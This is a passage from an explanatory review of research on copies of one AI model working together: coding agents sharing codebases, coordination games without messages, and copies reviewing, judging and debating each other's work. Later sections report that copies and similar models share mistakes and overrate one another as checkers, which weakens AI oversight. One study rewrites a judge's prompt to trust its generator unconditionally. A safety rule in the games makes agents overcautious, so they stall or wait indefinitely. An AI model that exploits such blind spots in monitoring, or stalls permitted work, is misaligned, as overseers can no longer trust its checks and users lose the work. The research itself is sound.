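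The remaining 26% are communication failures. In one run an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. Both agents then went ahead on assumptions that might not be compatible.

These shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 transcripts. With so small a sample, the margin of error on the 42% is about 14 percentage points, so the three causes could easily rank differently in a larger one.

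Khatua and colleagues suspect that the models' training contributes to the wrong expectations. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. An agent whose partner works in a separate workspace can't verify much of what the partner tells it, and may therefore fail to act on it. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, shared weights make the problem worse, because both agents are reluctant to act on what the other tells them.

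A partner could more easily rely on a message that contained something it could check, such as the exact first line of a new function. Hao Zhu, one of the study's lead researchers, told Stanford HAI that models "are trained not to use language in a social manner". He and his colleagues think the remedy is to train models on the results of joint work.

### Pairs that divided the work themselves

Some pairs coordinated well. In a small number of successful runs, the agents agreed on who would handle each part of the task, and both confirmed the split. Other pairs divided files or blocks of lines precisely enough that their edits couldn't conflict. In a third pattern, one agent wrote two complete plans, each specifying what both agents would do, and its partner only had to pick one. This keeps two identical agents from repeatedly making the same choice, because one proposes and the other decides.

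Khatua and colleagues describe these patterns as unprompted. That is fair for the division of roles and the negotiation, but the prompt told agents to divide files into line ranges. The successes still suggest that the models already had some of the ability they needed and used it unreliably.

### Agents working for different people

In *CooperBench*, the agents know from the start that they have a partner. But developers in a large company often don't know what their colleagues have asked an agent to change. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They used 155 pairs of requests, with each request written as if it came from a separate person.

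In 70 of the pairs, the requests are complementary, so one agent's code has to work with the other's. For example, one agent writes code that identifies a type of network switch, and the other uses that identification to label the switch's software. In the other 85 pairs, called contradictory, the obvious ways of carrying out the two requests are incompatible, though a single program can satisfy both.

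One contradictory pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether text is a valid variable name. The first request is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True", and the second is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". In one run with Claude Opus 4.8, the first agent rewrote the body of the function, while the second added its option to the old body. Each patch passed its own tests, but no method of merging them produced code that passed both sets of tests. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, the result passed both sets.

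Mediratta and colleagues varied when the agents worked, what they could see, how they could communicate and how software merged their patches. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 pairs, and six combinations of an open-weight model and an agent program on all of them. The table gives success rates for contradictory requests first, then for complementary ones.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of six open-weight setups |
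|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% / 86% | 60% / 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% / 77% | 60% / 71% |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% / 57% | 19% / 53% |
| At the same time, told that a partner exists | 26% / 60% | 19% / 58% |
| At the same time, messages in a shared file | 20% / 63% | 24% / 66% |
| At the same time, inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 32% / 77% | 28% / 64% |
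| At the same time, messages plus the partner's request | 56% / 83% | 48% / 71% |

The schedule mattered most. Working one after the other recovered most or all of the loss for about the same number of tokens as working separately. The second agent could read its partner's code, so it didn't need to predict it or trust a report about it. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a small study with GPT-5.5, supports this. In 7 of 28 cases, teams that split the work and merged it afterwards broke a feature that a solo agent had got right, while teams that worked in sequence never did. But the second agent has to wait for the first, and with a hundred agents the last one would wait for 99 others.

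Agents working in turn overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handoffs when they could read the history of edits as well as the current code, compared with 15% when they could read only the code. The transcripts suggest that an agent often mistook its partner's edits for a failed attempt at the agent's own task. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behavior and built on it.

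Better code from each agent wasn't enough either. When Opus 4.8 could run the tests, a single agent solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, while two agents with their own tests but no knowledge of each other solved 38%. Merging software fixed few of the failures. Without tests, unaware Opus agents solved 10% of the contradictory pairs when the software simply applied both patches, 14% with an ordinary merge and 16% with the conflict-fixing model from *CooperBench*. The open-weight models improved more with that model, from 9% with an ordinary merge to 19%, but stayed far below the 60% for one agent.

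### Why better conversations still failed

The Opus 4.8 agents were better at discussing what to build than the agents in *CooperBench*. In conversations about contradictory requests, they discussed the code that caused the problem 88% of the time and reached a concrete agreement on names, function definitions or ownership 59% of the time. In conversations about complementary requests, the figures were 76% and 74%.

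Most agents sent a message before they started editing, but they mainly checked for messages at the beginning and end of their work. They read only 21–23% of the messages before making their first edit, and left about a third unread. An agent that learns of a better design after writing its code has to decide whether to start again.

Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed because of small differences in variable names or the order of lines. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code. Theory predicts that identical agents will make matching choices like these.

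Mediratta and colleagues found that the two kinds of request usually failed in different ways. Across the parallel arrangements, both agents' patches passed their own tests in 58% of the contradictory failures, but nearly all of those patches conflicted in an ordinary merge. In 53% of the complementary failures, the patches merged but used incompatible names, function inputs or data formats. The Jinja agents had made the same mistake, so copies of a newer model still had difficulty agreeing on what to build.

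Merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18% when each agent was shown its partner's request. In 85% of the resulting conversations about contradictory requests, the agents assigned an owner to the disputed code. Pairs that did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, however, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which avoided the need to coordinate.

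Assigning an owner may help only if it settles who edits the disputed lines. The CooperBench project tested GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent and found conflicts in 81% of runs where agents declared ownership early and 71% of runs where they didn't. The two features in a *CooperBench* task almost always touch the same files, so agents can each own a feature and still make conflicting edits.

In all of these tests, researchers deliberately chose tasks that require coordination. The results show how copies handle coordination problems, but not how often those problems arise in ordinary software work.

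### Whether newer models lose less

Later tests on *CooperBench* allow a comparison with the original results.

| Model | How the pair shared work | Tasks | Solo | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Messages only | 652 | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Messages only | 50 | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Messages and shared code | 50 | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | Messages and shared code | About 650 | 56% | 51% |
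| GPT-5.5, different agent program | Messages and shared code | About 50 | 56% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The benchmark's standard pair | 47 | 55% | 28% |

The loss didn't shrink when the agents could only send messages. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 42% lower than one copy working alone, and two copies of GPT-5.5 scored 46% lower, although the GPT-5.5 figure comes from only 50 tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded on 26 of 47 tasks, while the standard pair succeeded on 13, half as many.

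The loss was much smaller when agents could read and copy each other's code through Git, the standard software for sharing and merging code. On the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.5 agents solved 51% of tasks, 5 percentage points fewer than a single agent. The pairs were only slightly faster, taking a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds per task, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent.

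Sharing code also created a new way to fail. In 32% of the pairs, the agents copied each other's work and settled on one feature's solution, so both ended up with the same patch and the other feature was lost.

The size of the loss also depends on the program that runs the model. CooperBench (2026) found that, with a different agent program, GPT-5.5 pairs sharing code scored 42%, while a single agent scored 56%. Pairs using the first program scored 50% on the same tasks, but the 8-point difference between the pairs' scores is close to the noise, which the project puts at about 7 percentage points. In a separate set of 50 runs with a lead agent, 22 failures came from patches that had merged cleanly. In some of these, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways.

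More organization can eliminate the loss. GPT-5.5 teams with a lead agent and a shared task list solved 61% of the full benchmark, more than a single agent did. Du and colleagues' pairs, which followed rules enforced by software, solved 28 of the 47 Opus tasks, two more than the single agent. Their system solved 79% of a larger set of 469 tasks, the highest score they report. They excluded the other 183 of the original 652 tasks as broken, so absolute scores on the full benchmark are less reliable than comparisons between solo agents and pairs on the same tasks.

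With the best messaging arrangement that Mediratta and colleagues tested, two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 lost about a tenth of the solo score on complementary requests but nearly half on contradictory ones. The loss may be smaller for the strongest models available in December 2026, which include neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5. However, access to a partner's code made far more difference than moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

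## Copies that must choose without agreeing first

Most of the pairs in the mazes and codebases could send each other messages. Games without messages test more directly whether copies can predict one another.

### A signal with no agreed meaning

In the cat-and-dog game that Hayler and colleagues used, Alice can remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points, or use the light to signal which animal she sees. Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice meant it. If he always guesses, signalling earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only when q is above 0.75. If the players each pick a convention by flipping a coin, q is 0.5 and signalling earns zero on average.

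Running the same model raises q only if the model consistently prefers one convention. Suppose each copy independently uses "light on means cat" with probability s and the opposite convention otherwise. Then q = s² + (1 − s)², so signalling is worthwhile only if the copies use the same convention at least 85% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro did have a steady preference. In one transcript, it recognized that the choice was arbitrary, then paired turning the light on with cat, the first option. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took the light as a warning and guessed dog. Each model described its reading as the usual or natural one.

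The models removed the wall less often when they learned that their partner was a copy, although this information ought to help a model that has a steady preference and do no harm to one that doesn't. GPT-5.2's rate fell from about 75% to 5%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, and this fell to about half. In Bob's role, the models guessed more often instead of declining.

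The choices also depended on wording that had no effect on the payoffs. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was a red or blue light than when it was a light that was on or off. Two copies that read different descriptions of the same situation may therefore make different choices.

More capable models and longer reasoning helped only sometimes. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. Pairs of GPT-5 mini averaged a score of 3.2 at low effort but 0.9 at high effort, because the model's reasoning more often led to the unsupported conclusion that a convention existed.

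### Whether a model can predict itself

A copy can use its own habits to predict its partner only if it can identify those habits accurately. Researchers have tested this ability by training models to answer questions about their own behavior, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The trained models predicted their own behavior better than other models that had learned the same facts about it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the models needed special training to do well. In its own experiments, a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched its word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed.

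The positive results also have a simpler possible explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study reporting that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. Copies should have an advantage under either explanation. But if similarity is the cause, a closely related model would be almost as good a partner as an exact copy.

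Models can also help others predict them by explaining their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But a copy can only benefit from its partner's explanation if the partner can send it.

The cat-and-dog game requires more than these tests do. Alice has to predict what the model would do in Bob's role, where it sees only a light. That choice depends in turn on what Bob thinks Alice would do.

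### A written rule for playing safe

Hayler and colleagues also tried giving every agent the same short set of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. The first version told agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention or on roles the players could equally well swap. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast then always removed the wall, raising their average scores from 4.5 and −0.75, respectively, to 5. In a later test of four models, all 16 combinations scored exactly 5. Giving agents examples of good play in other games didn't make them reliable.

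The rule can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can use the early rounds to settle on a convention and then score up to 10 points a round. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points without the rule and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 83, but both averaged 50 with it because they took the safe option every time. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge without both standing on it for long. The rule discouraged them from deciding arbitrarily who would go first, so they sometimes waited for each other indefinitely, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

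An automated search produced a shorter version, which begins "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". The shorter version improved Grok's results more than the first did. Neither version helped in a small form of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

Both texts are coordination structure, because they leave the weights unchanged and give every agent the same rule.

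### Programs written separately by one model

A model can also write a program that plays the game for it. In Hayler and colleagues' experiment, each program contained instructions for both Alice and Bob, so a program paired with itself usually scored close to 10. Pairing programs from separate runs was a harder test.

| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by this model | This model's programs with other models' |
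|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Shared weights helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 a lot here. GPT-5.2's programs nearly always used compatible signals, although the model had no reliable signaling code when it chose its moves one at a time. Claude's programs did much worse with each other than with other models' programs. However, each figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so a single mismatch changes it a lot.

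Many mismatches came from different assumptions about the natural order of the two light states. Some programs paired the first animal, cat, with "light on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired cat with "light off".

In six of the study's nine games, programs written by the same model did better on average than programs written by different models. They did equally well in two games and slightly worse in one. Many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty, but overall they suggest that sharing a model helps a little.

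Newer models do far better. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each agent up to two hours to write, test and revise a program that would work with unfamiliar partners. Every run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt. In one game, Overcooked V2, two players share the work in a kitchen. Averaged over six kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 179 when paired with themselves and 170 when paired with Astra programs from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's scored 185 and 176. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, playing only with themselves, scored 171 with themselves and −17 with agents from other training runs.

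The best current models can therefore find compatible strategies without consulting each other. They don't need shared weights to do this, since programs written by different models also worked well together. Astra with Fable was the best mixed combination.

The models also needed the right goal. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for a program that scored highly playing with itself, the stronger models wrote more specialized programs, and the gap between a program's score with itself and its score with another run's program widened. The chance to test and revise mattered too, so better models don't explain the whole improvement over the earlier study, in which each model wrote its program in one attempt.

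Written conventions helped even these models. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues paired the programs with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 points with the bot when Fable had to work out a strategy for itself, and 20.3 when it had read a description of the conventions. Two copies of the bot playing together scored 21.1.

### Matching and differing

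Some tasks require copies to make the same choice, and others require them to make different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 16 models and 301 people to name things like a city, a color or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match an unseen partner or avoid matching one. Each model's partner was another instance of the same model. The table shows how often two answers matched.

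| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of the same model matched far more often than people did, mostly because they already chose the same answer 58% of the time without trying to match. Trying added 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when they tried (79%) than when they didn't (89%).

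Some of the extra agreement came from reasoning about the partner. The models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match their partner's choice.

The same habits caused failures when copies had to give different answers. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time, even though only different answers earned a reward. The models often wrote, correctly, that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Copies differed more often when they were asked to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped, but it made it harder for copies to match when they needed to.

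Pairs of different models agreed less often under all three instructions, so they were worse at matching and better at differing. Ballestero and colleagues also varied whether the prompt described the partner as an identical copy or as another person. This changed how the models wrote about their partners but barely affected their success rates. In the cat-and-dog game, similar information had made the results worse.

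In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partners were running the same model and had them play a range of one-round games. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Three Gemma models scored above 0 when the copies had to make the same choice, but below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game. The paper attributes the weaker models' failures to the lack of a label that could break the tie. But it also describes running the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used those numbers to decide which copy made which choice.

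The strong results came from two-player games. In larger games with two teams of two or three agents, Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the 11 open-weight models. When each agent had three options, almost every score was below zero. None of the experiments included a partner running a different model, so they don't show how much being copies of the same model helped.

Copies trying to pick the same option can fail if they see the options in different orders. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models lists from which people often pick the same item because it stands out. GPT-oss-120B sometimes reasoned at length and then chose the first item, which can't work when each copy's list is in a random order. More reasoning didn't improve its results. Models from the same family matched more often than unrelated ones. Telling a mixed group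 of models to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to people raised their performance to the level of human players or above.

Other comparisons found no special benefit from playing with a copy. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of different large models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma as fully as pairs of copies did, but both players defected when one was a less cooperative 8-billion-parameter model. In another game, the players wanted to go out together but preferred different events. Nearly all pairs chose the first player's favorite, whichever models were playing. That event was also listed first, so the players may have chosen it for its position on the list rather than because the first player preferred it.

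*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams of language models in Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points, and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. Teams that combined the two models scored in between, as one would expect if scores depended on the players' ability and not on whether they shared weights.

### Deadlock at the dinner table

In the dining philosophers problem, agents that share resources must repeatedly make different choices from one another. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's version, five philosophers, all using the same model, share five forks and choose their moves at the same time. By default, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose legal moves at random deadlocked in 13%, and the difference between this and GPT-5.2's rate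 could be chance.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| An instruction to sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% |
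| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as about 16%. The improvements are still far too large to be due to chance.

One round of messages didn't help, probably because all the philosophers announced their plans at once and couldn't revise them. With three rounds, they could respond to each other before they moved. The ordering rule needed no messages. Even-numbered philosophers were told to reach for the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones for the left. This avoids the symmetry behind the classic impossibility proof, but it works only because the philosophers have different numbers. They also ate more than twice as often under this rule as when they were told to wait.

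The instruction to think about the others nearly eliminated deadlock, even though it gave the philosophers no rule to follow. This result provides some support for the claim that copies can predict one another. Gemini evidently had some of the ability it needed but didn't use it by default.

Taking turns solved the problem for most models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs. In the failed runs, Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, and many of those runs ended when time ran out. Hayler and colleagues cite a similar case with self-driving cars, a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works if the other driver goes ahead, but a car with the same policy will also wait.

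### Crowding the same resource

Larger groups face a similar problem when they share something with limited capacity. Economists call it the El Farol problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four agents decide in every round whether to request a resource, without exchanging messages. The agents knew the capacity and could see how many requests were made in recent rounds.

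Suppose each of N agents makes a request with probability p. If their choices are independent, the variance of the total number of requests is Np(1 − p). If the correlation between any two agents is ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p), which gives

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where A is the number of requests. For 100 agents that each make a request half the time, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5 if they choose independently. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 16.5. The average is still 50, but the total is much more likely to exceed a capacity of 60.

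In groups of four with room for two, larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that flipped fair coins would have exceeded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may synchronize more, but they caution that the runs differed in other ways, including the agents' assigned personalities. They didn't compare groups of copies with groups of different models.

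Correlation seems to explain little of the overload in the groups where every agent had the same personality. Each of these groups had three agents and capacity for one. Three "optimists" exceeded the capacity in 89% of rounds, yet Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between them, which raises the variance in the number of requests by about 12%. The agents exceeded the capacity because they made too many requests. Even with no correlation, three agents that each make a request 80% of the time would exceed it in about 90% of rounds.

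Shared habits can therefore cause crowding even when agents' choices aren't synchronized, because the agents can all overestimate the available capacity. Three "risk-averse" agents exceeded the capacity in only 25% of rounds, but caution can also lead to long waits. Across the whole study, agents that rarely made requests had a longest wait of 73.5 rounds on average.

Mori and Johnson recommend dividing the job between the model and ordinary software. The model can set the probability of making a request, and the software can then draw a random number for each agent.

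## Copies that check each other's work

Copies that favor the same arbitrary answer also tend to favor the same wrong one, so a copy that checks another's work may miss its errors. For example, if the model has learned something false about how a library function behaves, one copy may write code that relies on the mistake and the other may accept it as correct. This weakness adds to the problem of skipped or faulty checks, which made up about 17% of the failures in the MAST transcripts.

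### How much nine copies are worth

Suppose N agents judge the same set of answers. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, let v be the variance of that score, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the agents' average score is then v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N, by the same reasoning as for agents that crowd a shared resource. With independent errors, n agents would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

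n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Nine copies with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation. Here that limit is 2.

Copies can have correlated errors even though each one samples its text independently, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose a model is wrong 15% of the time on half of the questions and 85% of the time on the other half. The correlation between two copies' errors across all the questions is 0.49, so nine copies again count as about 1.8 independent judges. Majority voting corrects most of the model's occasional errors but makes its usual ones almost certain, so the vote of the nine is right on more than 99% of the first half and less than 1% of the second. Overall, the vote is right half the time, as often as a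 single copy.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent errors.

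People also disagree about some of these sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.7. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

In Kohli's panel, the errors of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so choosing a checker from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The panel contained no copies of the same model, so it doesn't show how correlated the errors of copies are.

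Larger comparisons show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Similar training may not explain all of this agreement, since some wrong options seem plausible to anyone. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

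A model grades less accurately when it shares mistakes with the model it is grading. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This bias matters for copies because a copy is the most similar judge a model could have. Goel and colleagues also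 found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved, so switching to a different checker may help less over time.

### Copies as reviewers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a checker helps when a model keeps writing new answers until the checker accepts one. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, so it is zero if the checker accepts everything. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

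The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. For the strongest model families, the gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. In pairs of different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking.

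Similarity may not be the only reason copies helped so little. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their own work while solving, in 96% and 73% of their outputs, so a second check by the same model may have had little left to find. The kind of task also mattered. Checking worked well on Sudoku, where anyone who knows the rules can verify a finished grid, but less well on factual questions, where the checker needs the same fact the solver was missing.

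A copy may have an advantage over the author because it starts with a fresh context. An author that has just argued for a design may defend it, while a new copy sees only the result. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a model found more errors in a new session than in the session where it had produced the work. Song later audited the records and discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. In the corrected results, published in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), the fresh reviewer had an F1 score of 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted. Reviewing twice in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than one fresh review. A fresh copy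 is therefore better than a repeated review by the author, but there is little evidence that it is better than the author's first review.

Song also tested reviewers that ran other models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the errors between them, while one fresh Opus 4.6 review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. These were the highest totals for each kind of pair. Depending on which runs were combined, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30–43%. Two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models.

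Part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer, did no better than the author's model. The best reviewer also depended on the material. The author's model scored 41% on code, where GPT-5.4 scored at most 37%, but 25% on tutorials, where GPT-5.4 scored up to 42%.

The experiment may understate how poorly copies check each other's work. Claude planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions, so they weren't mistakes it had failed to recognize. A copy may easily find a deliberately altered date and still overlook a false belief it shares with the author.

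Copies can be useful checkers when they have evidence besides their own judgment, such as the test result in the Flask run or the facts that only the partner had in the two-agent puzzles.

### Debate among copies

Debate gives agents a chance to correct each other before they vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three agents answer a question separately, then revise their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning. The majority answer counted as the group's. The table compares the group's accuracy before and after the debate.

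| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
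| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Each figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions, so changes of a point or two mean little. Debate made no clear difference to the accuracy of the GPT-4o-mini copies. It lowered the Llama copies' accuracy on all three kinds of question and the Mistral copies' on two.

Across the experiments, agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other two agents agreed with it. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling agents to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". But when Wynn and colleagues promised a reward for correct answers only, agents gave up right answers about as often as before, or more often.

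It is sensible for a copy to defer to two others that disagree with it if they reached their answers independently, but copies often don't. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, two copies are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent judges, so the dissenting copy should give their agreement less weight than it would give to two independent opinions.

These are small, old models, and current ones may be less easily swayed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which also used small models, found that copies did better when each corrected its own answer in isolation than when they debated without guidance. In the study's mixed teams, debate also used two to three times as many tokens.

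Debating agents can converge even when they don't share weights. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting in groups of different models and found that debate produced less varied work. The debated work scored higher for quality, about 85 compared with 79, so convergence can be worthwhile when a task has no single right answer.

### Same-model and mixed groups at equal cost

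Mixing models can make a group's errors less alike, but it can also add a model that is worse at judging answers. After debate, three Llama agents in the table scored 57.8% on general knowledge, and replacing one of them with Mistral lowered this to 43.6%. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten Qwen agents scored 58.8% on hard arithmetic problems, while a team of five Qwen and five Llama agents scored 33.7%. The mixed team scored about as low when its agents corrected their own answers in isolation, so debate wasn't the main cause of the drop.

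Other comparisons favor varied groups. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) gave same-model and varied groups equal amounts of computation, and the varied groups did better in nearly every case. Two agents with different models and different personas outperformed 16 identical agents. Different personas helped even when the agents shared a model, so a developer can get part of the benefit by giving copies different instructions.

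Debate itself adds little over a majority vote that uses the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. It compared a three-round debate among three models, which produces nine answers, with a majority vote over nine separate answers from the same models. The vote was slightly more accurate. Pooling votes from different small models also did substantially better than the best of those models alone.

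Studies disagree partly because they compare mixed groups with different baselines. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed debates only occasionally beat the best same-model group. *PACE* (2026) reexamined an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B in four debate systems. In all four, the mixed group beat the average of the two same-model groups, but in one it did worse than GPT-4o-mini by itself. That study didn't report how much computation each group used. Mixing is therefore reasonable for a developer who has several models of similar strength or doesn't know which is best. If one model is clearly stronger, its copies may do better than a mixed group despite their shared mistakes.

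### A checker with orders to trust

A checker's instructions can matter more than its model. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected faults into teams whose agents all ran the same model, either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. In one team, Table-Critic, a generator answers questions about tables, a judge checks its reasoning and a refiner corrects what the judge rejects. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to make it trust the generator unconditionally, then inserted errors into the generator's reasoning.

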